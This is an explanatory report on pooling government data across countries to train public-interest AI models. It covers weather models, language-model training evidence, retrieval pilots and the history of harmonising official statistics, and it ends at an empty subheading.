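# Pooling Government Data Across Countries to Train Public-Interest AI Models

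## Government data, model training and the public interest

Government data is information that public bodies collect or produce in their work, whether published or confidential. Several countries can pool such data by letting AI developers use it together under shared rules, and this has gone furthest in weather forecasting. Satellites, aircraft, ships and buoys provide millions of observations every day, and many forecasting centres draw on the same global observing system, as Dahoui, English and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behind every forecast*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly, has used decades of these records to build ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1940 to the present that anyone may download. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI forecasting models, including some from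 Google, Microsoft, Huawei and ECMWF, all trained mainly on ERA5. In October 2026, a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana. The hurricane came ashore near Destin, on the Panhandle, Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

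Weather data is unusually easy to pool across countries because it contains no personal information and uses standard units. Most other government data lacks at least one of these advantages. Medical records are private, for example, and national statistical offices may count the unemployed differently.

### What governments hold

Government data is attractive because of the state's reach. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts, points out that state-held data can be close to comprehensive, accurate and timely, and that public funding can sustain it for decades. But the data is not always comprehensive, accurate or timely in practice, and a register that a ministry still keeps on paper is none of these to a developer. Government data falls into six kinds.

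| Kind of data | Examples | What developers can train with it |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Laws, court judgments, parliamentary debates | Language models; tools that summarise legislation |
| Official statistics | Censuses, price indices, labour surveys | Models that predict from tables, such as future demand for school places |
| Physical observations | Weather readings, satellite images, soil surveys | Forecasts of weather, floods and harvests |
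| Records about people | Patient files, benefit registers, identity photographs | Diagnostic tools, eligibility checks, face recognition |
| Archives | Scanned letters, maps, old broadcasts | Handwriting and speech recognition; language models with historical range |
| Translations | One law or treaty in several languages | Machine translation |

Official statistics include both public and confidential data. A statistical office publishes average income by district but keeps the underlying household returns confidential. A model trained on the returns is very different, legally and ethically, from one trained on the averages.

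Records about people carry the most risk, and some are also scarce enough to be valuable. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), a study for GPAI, describes a 2018 deal in which CloudWalk, a face-recognition company, was to supply Zimbabwe's government with a secure digital identity system ahead of national elections. According to the study, CloudWalk obtained the national database of Zimbabwean faces, a rare resource for developing face recognition that works on Africans. At the time, Zimbabwe had no law on personal data or on sending it abroad, so its citizens had no such legal protection.

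### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it (often billions of them), until the model's output comes close to the training examples. In pretraining, the first and broadest round, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text and learns grammar and a good deal of general knowledge. Fine-tuning is a later, narrower round on selected data that fits the model to a particular job.

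ECMWF trained its own AI model, AIFS, in two stages. According to the development procedure published by GEWEX (2026), an international climate research project, the model first learned to make a single forecast six hours ahead from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. ECMWF then fine-tuned it on data for 2016 to 2022 from its daily forecasting system, with forecasts running out to 72 hours. The model learns the general behaviour of the atmosphere from the long record, and fine-tuning on the short one adapts it to the data it will receive in daily use.

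Fine-tuning also lets a public body start from somebody else's model instead of pretraining its own. *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* (2024), a study of how generative AI uses open data, includes the example of LLaMandement. France's finance ministry took a language model that Meta had released and fine-tuned it on amendments to bills, so that it could write the summaries officials need. A small, well-chosen set of government documents can therefore be very useful for fine-tuning, even if it would be a negligible part of a pretraining corpus. Such a set can also be more sensitive. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Public AI* that fine-tuning data is usually specific to one field, and that fields such as health and finance depend on sensitive records.

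Retrieval gives a model access to data without changing its weights. When a question comes in, software searches a store of documents or a database and passes the results to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Census GPT, another example from *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?*, turns a question in ordinary English into a query on census tables. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, sees a similar use for government data in chatbots that answer citizens' questions.

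If a ministry repeals a rule or finds an error in a table, it can replace the file, and a retrieval system will use the new version the same day. Replacing or deleting the file doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, so the model's owner has to retrain it or accept the error. Retrieval also makes it much easier to let a country withdraw its data later.

### What counts as a pool

A pool is an arrangement that lets people use several countries' data together under shared rules, whether or not anyone copies the data to one place. One example is TIGGE, which *TIGGE at 20* (Snell 2026) describes as a shared international archive in which researchers have compared forecasts from the world's weather centres for two decades. The forecasts are ensembles, meaning that each centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results spread. No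 single centre's archive would have allowed these comparisons.

An open-data portal is a website on which one government lists and releases its own datasets. Combining data from several portals can look similar to pooling, but the countries have made no agreement with each other. A developer who downloads health statistics from thirty national portals therefore has to reconcile thirty licences and thirty sets of categories.

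In a bilateral exchange, two governments swap data, usually for a stated purpose such as catching tax evasion. This works well for two countries, but if thirty countries each exchanged data with all the others this way, they would need 435 separate agreements, and a newcomer would have to negotiate thirty more. A pool replaces these agreements with one set of rules that a newcomer can accept or refuse.

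The common rules of a data marketplace are rules of sale. Each seller sets a price and a licence. Once the buyer has the dataset, the seller has no further say in its use and no claim on what other sellers offer. Members of a pool normally have a continuing say in how their data is used and a claim on what other members contribute.

### Four ways of supplying developers

An agreement among countries to pool data leaves open how the data will reach whoever trains the model. The experience of individual governments is the best available guide to this question. Adams and colleagues distinguish four routes: open data, contracts, data stewardship and public-private partnerships.

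Open data is data that anyone may use and redistribute at little or no cost. ERA5 is one example, and ECMWF's *Reanalysis* describes a version ready for AI training under CC BY 4.0, a standard licence that allows reuse for any purpose if users credit the source. Open release rules out personal data because it gives everyone the same access. It also favours those with enough computing power to use the data. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier GPAI warning that open access can let existing commercial interests appropriate public data.

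Under a contract, a government gives data to a named developer on written terms, which work only if they are enforced. In late 2015 a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service agreed to share records with DeepMind, which was building an app to speed up the diagnosis of acute kidney injury. The company received 1.6 million patients' health information. The parties bypassed the safeguards then in force, and Adams and colleagues write that the facts became public only through an investigation that the data-protection regulator ordered after complaints. Later agreements between the health service and DeepMind took far more care over consent. In 2021 Nigeria's government gave its social protection database to a contractor whose algorithm identified poor city-dwellers eligible for pandemic cash payments. It also passed data to telephone companies. The country then had a data protection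 regulation but no full statute.

Data stewardship puts a trusted intermediary between the people or bodies that supply data and those who want to use it. Taiwan's Health Passbook, a government app launched in 2014, lets patients choose which outside services may receive their health records. The government vets the services beforehand and never hands over the records itself. This respects consent about as well as any system could, but it moves one person's data at a time, and Adams and colleagues concede that it will not deliver data in bulk. Trusts, in which independent trustees owe a legal duty to the contributors, might do so, though few governments have adopted them. Aclimate, a Colombian tool that advises farmers on their crops, comes closer to a pool, with data from the government, an international research organisation and farmers' collectives. None of that data was personal, and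 the study recommends that hesitant governments also start with non-personal data.

In a public-private partnership, government and companies build a data-sharing channel together and both use it. Norway's tax authority and its banks have one for loan applications. If the applicant consents, the bank uses a public platform called Altinn to get figures the state already holds. Such partnerships raise worries about favouritism, since a firm inside the partnership gains something its competitors lack.

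These categories overlap. A partnership relies on contracts, and a steward may publish some of its data openly. The evidence is also thin. Adams and colleagues complain that governments release little information about such transfers, and four cases from four countries, two of them in health, cannot show which route works best. They do show that trouble tends to start with who decides. In Britain and Nigeria, officials decided for the people in the records, while in Taiwan people decided for themselves.

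### When a model serves the public interest

Public money or public data in a model's history does not make it a public-interest model. Two white papers offer tests. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that argues for public investment in AI, names three features:

- **Public access.** Everyone can use the model, free or at cost.
- **Public accountability.** The public has ultimate control over the system, which goes further than outside audits of a private one.
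- **Lasting public benefit**, or in the Network's words "permanent public goods". Someone pays for upkeep over the long term, and no private owner can fence the model off later.

Sieker and colleagues, writing for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, also use three tests: public attributes (whether something is open), public functions (whether it serves a public goal) and public control. They add a six-level scale because almost nothing passes all three. Alia, a Spanish language model that a public institute trained on a public supercomputer, is at the top level. OLMo, an American model whose makers publish the code and training data, is one level lower because it relied on Google's machines. The scale is slightly at odds with their claim that public control is the minimum condition, since the lowest levels have hardly any. It makes more sense to treat the scale as a measure of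 how public something is, and the three tests as the threshold for calling it public.

AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, is fairly easy to classify as public-interest AI. ECMWF publishes the weights for anyone to run, its member states govern it, and it has forecast the weather for decades. Other cases are harder to classify.

A government might train a language model on its own records and its neighbours', keep the weights on a ministry's servers, and let people use the model through a website. Alek Tarkowski, a co-author of the 2025 white paper, would not call this public AI, since he argues in his talk *A data pathway to building public AI* that public AI is impossible without open-source AI. The Public AI Network's wording is less strict, because a free website can be "free or at-cost" even if the weights are closed. The Network also sees a drawback in publishing them. Public builders without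 public computing power have to release their weights if anyone is to use the model, and then they depend on outside funding while commercial hosts earn money from running it. A closed model can charge a small fee and cover its own costs. If the training data included confidential records, withholding the weights may also be prudent, because anyone who has them can probe the model without limit for records it has memorized.

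Accountability is the harder test for this model. A ministry that admits no outside auditors gives the public very little control, whoever owns the servers. Pooling data across countries weakens that control further, because citizens of the other countries cannot vote out the government that holds the weights. The benefit also may not last, because a new minister can switch the website off, whereas copies of published weights remain available even if the publisher withdraws them. Closed weights need not disqualify a state's model, but whether it serves the public interest then depends on the terms attached to it. The contributing countries would need equal access to the service, an auditor who can see everything, and probably a copy of the weights held by a second country.

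A company can also train a model on public data and give it away. Google DeepMind (2026) trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an archive that merges storm records from weather agencies around the world and covers nearly 5,000 storms. In tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model gave on average over a day more warning than other leading models. Google announced in *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) that it was open-sourcing the model to researchers worldwide. Three months later it also opened two large weather datasets, described in Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026).

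This release provides better access than many governments do. It also avoids a fault that Sieker and colleagues find in the open-weight models of Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, whose makers disclose too little about their training data. But only Google decides what it builds next and whether to release it. The published weights will remain available, but a forecasting model becomes less accurate as observing systems and the climate change, so someone has to retrain it. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*, the successor's forecasts reach people through Google's own products, Search, Maps and Gemini.

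The cyclone model fails on accountability and its lasting benefit is doubtful, but it may still save more lives than most models that pass. Sieker and colleagues allow for this, saying that closed, private systems can serve public goals too. The tests measure whether the public can count on a model and correct its course, not how good it is today. A binding promise to keep releasing retrained weights would bring Google's model much closer to passing. The countries that supply the data could ask for such a promise in return, but the licence on the training-ready ERA5 requires only credit.

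## Does pooling government data make better models?

A country can ask for something in return only if its data is worth having. The argument that pooled government data makes better models needs four things to be true:

1. Government data makes models better at tasks that matter to the public.
2. Other countries' data adds something that a country's own data lacks.
3. Companies won't supply the same thing by themselves.
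4. People will use the models that result.

The best evidence that pooling government data makes better models comes from weather forecasting, but few other kinds of data are as easy to share. Many of the recent experiments outside weather test language models, and their results are much more mixed.

### Government text as training material

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders don't know how much government text their models have learned from. Open collections that list their sources give a rough idea. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. About 407 billion tokens, a fifth of the total, are in a category called Open Government. Files from the US patent office make up half of that category, and documents from EU institutions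 make up about a quarter. Much of the rest consists of French official publications, American court opinions and company reports to financial regulators. The government share is higher if one counts state archives, because the old newspapers and books that national libraries have scanned are in a separate category.

A large share of a collection doesn't guarantee a large share of what a model learns from. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected 7.6 terabytes of openly licensed text, mainly in English, and then worked out how much of each source to feed to their own models, called Comma. The sizes they list give these shares for government and court documents:

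| Source | Share of raw text | Share after filtering | Share of Comma's training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 13.3% | 36.0% | 4.1% |
| US court decisions | 1.0% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| US Government Publishing Office | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Hansard (UK parliamentary record) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| US federal regulations | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All five | 15.5% | 43% | 8.5% |

The share rises after filtering because the filters remove about 95% of the computer code, which makes up most of the raw collection. It then falls by four-fifths because the team trained a separate small model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. Comma was trained on only a quarter of the patents and of the Publishing Office's hearings and budget reports, but it made six passes through scientific papers and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It also made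 six passes through Hansard, which was too small to test separately, because the team assumed that small sources were good. The team left government text out of the last stage of training, which used only high-quality sources.

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on several datasets and gave them seven tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning. The model trained on KL3M, a collection that consists almost entirely of government documents, had the lowest average score (36.2), and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered crawl of the web, had the highest (43.7). The choice of tests explains some of the gap, because success on one of them depends heavily on text about hobbies, sports and personal life, which governments write little about.

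Citizens' questions to their government are a fairer test. In 2024 the Open Data Institute ran two experiments to see whether language models draw on British government data. The first used unlearning, a further round of training that makes a model lose chosen material, to remove the content of government websites and measure how well the model still answered citizens' questions. The second checked whether models knew the contents of datasets on data.gov.uk, the national open-data portal. The websites proved important to the models, more for some subjects than for others, but the datasets did not. Unlearning is imprecise, since it can damage related knowledge and the same facts may survive in other sources, such as a charity's advice page. The contrast is still plausible, because web crawlers easily pick up the ordinary prose of a page about child benefit, while a spreadsheet sits behind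 a download link and is hard to interpret without its notes.

Training a model on government pages doesn't make it reliable on their contents. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, on subjects from tax to fostering. The questions imitate those of people of different ages, incomes and education, in the style of real Reddit posts. They then put the questions to 11 models from five families, including Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's, and used a language model to grade the answers.

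No model family was clearly ahead. Accuracy varied so much that the researchers thought it undermined the models' usefulness, and the models gave long answers and seldom declined to answer. The benchmark is limited because its reference answers come from a Qwen model, it also tested Qwen models, and human annotators checked only 100 pairs. All 11 models predate February 2026, and newer ones probably do better. But the models' overconfidence is a separate problem from gaps in their knowledge, and it's doubtful that more government text would fix it.

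### The Norwegian experiment

The cleanest test of a state-held collection comes from Norway, where the culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors whose work trains AI. The National Library and two universities set up the Mímir project and built two training sets, described in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The base set had 40 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, computer code, out-of-copyright books and official documents. The extended set had 82 billion, mainly because it added publishers' books and newspapers from the library's collection, many of them held under Norway's legal deposit law.

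The team trained models of seven billion parameters on each set for the same number of steps. Some models started from scratch and others from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The team also briefly fine-tuned copies of all four models on nearly 5,000 written instructions. The scores below are totals across nine skills, such as summarising, translating and reading comprehension in Norwegian, with a maximum of 900.

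| Model | Without the publishers' collections | With them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| From scratch, then instructions | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| From Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| From Mistral 7B, then instructions | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

The library's collections improved a model trained from scratch, but they helped less as the model got other training. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. The amount of data may matter most, with more data helping little beyond a certain point. Or Mistral 7B may already have been trained on similar Norwegian text, which outsiders can't check because its makers haven't disclosed their data. The kind of text also mattered. Extra training on newspapers alone raised the from-scratch model's score by 6.4%, while extra training on fiction lowered it by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied.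 When some rights-holders later objected to the release of the models, the team removed about a billion words of newspapers from the base set and trained new models, which did about as well as the old ones.

Mímir provides only limited evidence about the value of government data. Laws, parliamentary debates and official reports were in both training sets, so the experiment couldn't measure what they add. It measured the value of private works held by a public body. It also added together scores that measure quite different things, and the team didn't check whether the smallest differences were statistically significant. Even so, the results suggest that adding a national collection to a good existing model is unlikely to improve its general ability much. Gains are more likely on narrow tasks, where little other text covers the same material.

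### What other countries' data adds

A simple formula can illustrate the claim that foreign data helps. Suppose a model's error falls as training data grows, with error = k × D^(−0.25), where D is the amount of data and k is a constant. The exponent and all the figures that follow are assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose ten countries hold equal amounts of data, and each country's records are as useful to the others as to itself. Pooling multiplies D by ten, so the error falls by about 44%, to 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56 of its old level. If a foreign record is only a tenth as useful as a domestic one, because the language, the diseases or the official categories differ, each country has the equivalent of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times its own data, and the error falls by about 15%. If it is a hundredth as useful, the error falls by about 2%.

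A country could get nearly the same 15% cut by doubling its own data. A ministry with many unscanned files might therefore do better to buy scanners than to negotiate with nine neighbours. The cuts also depend on the exponent, and would shrink from 44% and 15% to 21% and 6% if it were 0.1 instead of 0.25.

The example also assumes that all the countries are the same size. If a country with one unit of data joins a country with 100 units, and a foreign record is again worth a tenth of a domestic one, the small country cuts its error by 45% and the large one by about 0.025%. Small countries have far more to gain, and a large country needs some other reason to join.

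Mímir gives indirect evidence, for Norwegian, of how useful foreign records are. Mistral 7B scored 448 on the Norwegian tests before the team trained it further, which beat both models trained from scratch. It did far better than the from-scratch base model on world knowledge (59 against 41) and reading comprehension (57 against 38), but much worse on summarising Norwegian (10 against 32) and somewhat worse on grammar and usage (31 against 38). Further training on the base set corrected much of this weakness and raised the total to 480.

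So foreign text helped a lot with some skills and very little with others, and a single figure such as a tenth does not reflect this difference. General knowledge carried over from English fairly well, but the ability to write decent Norwegian had to come from Norwegian text.

This supports the claim that foreign data helps, but not necessarily the case for pooling government data. The foreign data that helped Norway was ordinary English text that came with a free, downloadable model, so no other government had to contribute anything. The case for pooling is much stronger when the web can't supply the data. A country with three recorded cases of a rare disease can't train a diagnostic model on them, and the only other cases are in foreign hospitals. The same is true of extreme floods and newly arrived crop pests. For data like this, a foreign record may be as useful as a domestic one, provided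 that both countries recorded the same things in the same way.

### What companies leave undone

Companies already do some of the work that advocates of pooling want governments to do. Google opened its cyclone model to researchers. The French company Pleias gathered documents for Common Corpus from the EU, the United States, the UN and elsewhere without any agreement among them. Anyone can do the same with text that is already online under an open licence.

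Still, the usual sources miss a good deal. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. They had collected large sets of PDF files, while general crawlers mostly pick up web pages. Many governments also publish little that anyone could collect. All the government text in the Common Pile is American apart from Hansard, partly because work by US federal employees carries no copyright.

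Common Corpus contains 128 million words of Hindi and 192 million words of Welsh, although Hindi has several hundred times as many speakers. It has about 250 million words of Norwegian, while the publishers' books and newspapers in Mímir came to 26 billion, roughly a hundred times as many. A company can crawl what a state has published, but it can't decide to publish the rest. The claim that markets won't provide this data is therefore fairly strong.

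The case for pooling data is stronger than the case for governments building their own models. The commercial models in CitizenQuery answered British questions without any special agreement with the British government, and Mistral 7B was useful in a language that its makers had not prioritized. Companies are least likely to build models where few customers can pay, such as for flood warnings in poor regions or speech recognition in a small language. Even there, if a government releases good data, a company or university may build the model anyway. That would be a success for pooling, although the model would not be publicly controlled.

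### Will anyone use a public model?

The Comma models are a useful guide to what a public builder could achieve with lawful, openly licensed data. On 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the Comma model from the larger training run averaged 57.4. Llama 2, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with a similar budget, averaged 55.8, and an early DeepSeek model averaged 58.8. At that scale, restricting the data to open text reduced performance only slightly, if at all.

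But Llama 2 dates from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size from April 2025, which averaged 71.3. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Comma scored 50 and Qwen3 scored 77. On a programming test, Comma scored 44 and Qwen3 scored 95. The main reason is that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Comma on two trillion. All of Common Corpus would amount to about 6% of Qwen3's training data, and its government text to about 1%. Qwen3 8B was a small model, and the leading commercial systems of late 2026 are far stronger, so the gap the public would notice is wider than the gap in these scores.

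People who want a general assistant will therefore choose a commercial one, as some governments do. When the Open Data Institute announced its findings on citizens' questions, it noted that the British government had just agreed partnerships with Anthropic and Meta, including pilots of AI assistants for public services. Britain made these agreements even though it has better official text than almost any other country.

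Advocates of public AI reply that they care more about control and permanence than about test scores. Sieker and colleagues make public control the minimum condition for this reason. This is a fair point about the purpose of a public model, but it doesn't answer the claim about use, because the public gains nothing by controlling a model that nobody uses.

Many people use models without choosing them. A villager who gets a flood warning doesn't know which system produced it. French finance officials get summaries of amendments from LLaMandement because their ministry built it into their work. In cases like these the public body picks the model, and a narrow model that does one job well can be cheaper or more private than a general one.

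Mímir also suggests that continuing to train an existing open-weight model on pooled data is a cheaper way to reach useful quality. Even without the publishers' collections, the model that started from Mistral 7B scored 16% higher than the one that started from scratch. The drawback is that the builder inherits whatever was in the original training data. De la Rosa and colleagues later wished they had also used a fully documented model such as OLMo.

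### Connecting models to official data instead

If commercial models will stay ahead, governments could leave the training to others and give those models a reliable way to look up government data. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2026) is testing this idea with Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General. The foundation is a non-profit that created CKAN, the software behind most of the world's open-data portals. In the pilot, citizens ask questions in ordinary language and get answers that link to the official dataset used. The system connects to the data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI tools call outside databases. A parallel pilot is under way in Uruguay, and the foundation says its design will work with any language model and will not be limited to CKAN (*New Uruguay OKFN partnership*, 2026).

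This avoids the hardest parts of the case for pooled training, because the government doesn't have to match anyone's training budget and people can keep the assistant they already use.

The developers reported their first lessons in June in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026). Brazil chose a dataset on parliamentary amendments, one of the most requested on its portal, and Uruguay chose its National Energy Balance, which covers energy imports, generation and capacity. Both governments supplied frequently asked questions, which the developers used as tests.

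Connecting a model to the data was fairly easy, but documenting what the data meant took longer. Someone had to write down which kinds of amendment the Brazilian dataset includes, whether they are comparable, and whether "import" in Uruguay's figures covers energy that only passes through the country. Neither a developer nor a model can infer this from a column heading.

In one test the system attributed a change in Uruguay's energy figures to "climate factors", although the dataset contained nothing about climate. The explanation sounded reasonable, and someone who knew the data had to catch the mistake. A link to the source doesn't prevent such mistakes, because it shows where a number came from, not whether the data supports the explanation. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *An Honest Reflection on the Integration of LLMs into Open Data Portals* (2026) had already acknowledged that the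 most widespread uses of AI depend on a human supervisor who knows the subject well enough to spot errors. Ordinary citizens asking about energy imports don't have such a supervisor. As of June the team hadn't begun testing with users, so there are no figures on how often the system misleads people.

Another argument for official connections is that models do badly without them. At the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez asked models questions that depend on public education and workforce data. The models explained concepts well, but their answers were much worse when a question needed a specific figure, such as enrolment at one school. Simperl, in *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, argues that official datasets are so scattered and awkward to use that AI agents skip them and take statistics from less reliable websites. This is consistent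 with the Open Data Institute's finding that models' knowledge includes very little of the content of data.gov.uk. The U.S. Digital Corps' *MCP Report* recommends that American agencies build official connections and list them in a central federal register, so that authoritative sources remain available alongside those made by outsiders.

Retrieval suits questions whose answer exists in a document or table. It can find the current rate of a benefit, last year's electricity imports or the text of a regulation, and it can show where the answer came from. Training is a poor way to teach a model such facts, because they change and the model may get a number slightly wrong. A government that cares mainly about these questions therefore has little reason to join a training pool.

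But many uses of government data don't involve looking up a document. ECMWF's forecasting model learned how the atmosphere behaves from decades of weather records, and it predicts weather that isn't in any record yet. Models that read old handwriting, find tumours in scans or recognise speech in a regional language need thousands of examples during training. Retrieval also depends on a model that understands what it retrieves. Mistral 7B scored 10 for summarising Norwegian, so it could not have explained a Norwegian regulation well even if given the right page. Larger models now handle Norwegian much better, so this problem mainly affects languages with far less text. Retrieval is also a problem for confidential records, since a public chatbot can't be allowed to quote someone's patient file.

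Retrieval also leaves control of the model with the company that supplies it. If the company withdraws the model, changes its price or alters how it treats official sources, a government that has built its services on that model has to adapt. The Open Knowledge Foundation reduces this risk by supporting any model, so that a government can switch suppliers. The risk disappears only if the government holds the model's weights.

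Countries still need to cooperate when their models use retrieval. The Brazilian and Uruguayan pilots share an architecture, which the Foundation hopes other countries will copy, but each pilot answers questions about its own country's data. A citizen who wants to know which country imports more energy per person needs both databases and a common definition of imports. If one country counts energy in transit as an import and the other doesn't, a model can retrieve both figures correctly and still give the wrong answer.

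## Comparable data: lessons from official statistics and open-data portals

Two figures are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference in the world and not in how people measured it. Two countries' energy import figures are not comparable if only one country counts transit. Insee's *Principle 14* (2023), a page from France's statistical office on the European Statistics Code of Practice, adds that people should be able to combine related data from different sources and use them together. Statisticians usually achieve this by harmonisation, which means recoding data from different countries so that each category means the same thing everywhere.

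### How two definitions teach a model a false pattern

Germany counts its unemployed in two ways. The Federal Employment Agency counts people who have registered as unemployed. According to *Population and labour market*, from the economic research institute IWH, they must have no job or work less than 15 hours a week, and they must be looking for at least 15 hours of work. The Federal Statistical Office uses the International Labour Organization (ILO) definition. The OECD's similar definition counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for it and have recently taken steps to find it. One hour of paid work in a week is enough to count as employed.

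A shop assistant who works ten hours a week and has registered to look for a full-time job is unemployed in the registered count but employed in the ILO count. A jobless person who answers advertisements but has never registered is unemployed only in the ILO count. The Federal Employment Agency's *The labour market in June 2026* (2026) gives a registered rate of 6.2% for June, and its *The labour market in July 2026* (2026) gives an ILO rate of 4.0% for the same month. The gap is roughly a million people.

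Suppose two countries, A and B, both have labour markets identical to Germany's. A publishes only the registered unemployment rate, 6.2%, and has a minimum wage of €14 an hour. B publishes only the ILO rate, 4.0%, and has a minimum wage of €10. A developer puts both figures in one "unemployment rate" column and trains a model on it. The model associates a €4 higher minimum wage with 2.2 points more unemployment, or 0.55 points per euro. It then predicts that a third country would have 1.1 points more unemployment if it raised its minimum wage from €10 to €12, even though the gap between A and B comes entirely from how they measure unemployment.

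More data of the same kind doesn't correct this error. Random errors tend to cancel out as records accumulate, but a difference in definitions affects every figure from country A, so twenty more years of data would make the model more confident without making it more accurate. Telling the model which country each figure comes from works if the gap between the definitions stays constant, but in Germany it doesn't. In May 2026 the registered unemployment rate was 6.3% and the ILO rate was 3.7%, a gap of 2.6 points. By June the gap was 2.2 points, because the registered rate had fallen and the ILO rate had risen. A model that learns a separate baseline for each country also ignores the differences between countries, which may have been the reason for pooling the data.

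### From the congresses of 1853 to SDMX

Statisticians recognised the problem in the nineteenth century. In 1853 the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet helped organise the first International Statistical Congress in Brussels, and eight more sessions followed, the last in 1876. Delegates voted for common definitions, but their resolutions were not binding, and countries complied only if their own officials were persuaded. In 1855 the congress adopted a list of 139 causes of death, a compromise between two rival proposals, but many countries never used it. The congresses ended after Bismarck stopped German officials from taking part in their permanent commission.

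A later list of causes of death did much better. The International Statistical Institute, a scholarly body that took over from the congresses in 1885, adopted a new list in 1893, and from 1900 governments met about every ten years to revise it. The World Health Organization now maintains the list's successor, the International Classification of Diseases, and member states must use it for mortality statistics unless they formally object. Regular revision probably mattered as much as the legal requirement, because most countries had adopted the list before they were required to use it.

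The League of Nations tried to make national statistics comparable by treaty. The International Convention relating to Economic Statistics, signed in Geneva in December 1928, required the states that ratified it to compile and publish figures on trade, production, agriculture and prices, and to follow common rules for trade statistics. States could attach reservations, and the League could not fine those that failed to comply. It relied on publicity and on a committee of experts, who drew up a minimum list of goods that every country should report separately. The UN later built its own trade classification on that list.

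The UN Statistical Commission, set up in 1946, returned to issuing recommendations. Its 24 member states agree on standards such as the system of national accounts and the programme of censuses every ten years. No country has to follow them, but lenders and investors want accounts they can compare, donors often help to pay for censuses in poorer countries, and members of the International Monetary Fund must by treaty supply the Fund with economic data. Labour statisticians work similarly. In 2023 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians (2023) amended its 2013 resolution on work and unemployment statistics, whose stated aim is to guide countries.

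The European Union is the main exception. Its regulations require member states to run a labour force survey with a common definition of unemployment, and the European Commission can take a state that doesn't to court. Germany can therefore report an unemployment figure comparable with its neighbours' and keep its count of registered unemployed people for running its own benefits system.

The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics cover how statistical offices behave. European statisticians drafted them in the early 1990s, when formerly communist countries were rebuilding their statistical offices. The Statistical Commission adopted them in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. They aren't binding, but many countries have written them into their statistics laws, which are. (A falsified figure can still follow every international definition.)

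Two of the ten UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics matter most for pooling. The ninth promotes the use of international concepts and classifications. The sixth requires statistical offices to keep data about individuals strictly confidential and use them exclusively for statistical purposes. A model that estimates how many school places a district will need arguably serves a statistical purpose, but one that decides whether a particular family gets a benefit does not, even if both were trained on the same records.

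SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange) is a system for exchanging statistics between offices. Seven organisations, including Eurostat, the IMF, the OECD and the World Bank, launched it in 2001, and it later became an international technical standard. Each figure comes with codes that describe it. A German figure of 4.0, for example, might carry codes for "monthly", "Germany", "unemployment rate", "ILO definition" and "June 2026". Each type of table has a published list of the codes it needs. Using SDMX is generally voluntary for countries, but a statistical office that does can send the same file to several international bodies instead of filling in a questionnaire for each.

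SDMX makes differences visible but does not remove them. If A and B both used a code that meant only "unemployment rate", the model could still learn the false link with the minimum wage from technically perfect files. If they used separate codes for the registered and the ILO rate, a program could avoid mixing them, but someone would still have to produce a comparable figure.

### IPUMS International: harmonising census records

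IPUMS International, a project at the University of Minnesota, makes census data from different countries comparable. It distributes microdata, which are records of individual people and households. By 2012 it had negotiated the same agreement with 98 national statistical offices, 21 of them in Europe.

IPUMS International's *Letter of Understanding*, a template from 2003, is about a page long. The statistical office keeps ownership of its data and lets the university distribute it for teaching, research and publishing. Any other use needs the office's written approval in advance. The university must give the office copies of the harmonised data, the documentation and regular reports on who is using them. If the parties can't settle a dispute amicably, it goes to an arbitrator drawn by lot from a Paris Chamber of Commerce list. The template also provides for the World Health Organization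 to receive a copy of the data for its own research.

No law requires statistical offices to sign agreements with IPUMS International, so the services they get in return matter. *Welcome Data Partners!* lists archival storage, harmonisation, documentation, screening of applicants and technical support to researchers. Many older census files, especially in developing countries, were at risk of being lost because nobody used them after the office had printed its tables. The agreement works well for an office in this position because it gets its own data back in better condition. It is less attractive to a rich office that already has an archive and a service for researchers.

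#### How the recoding works

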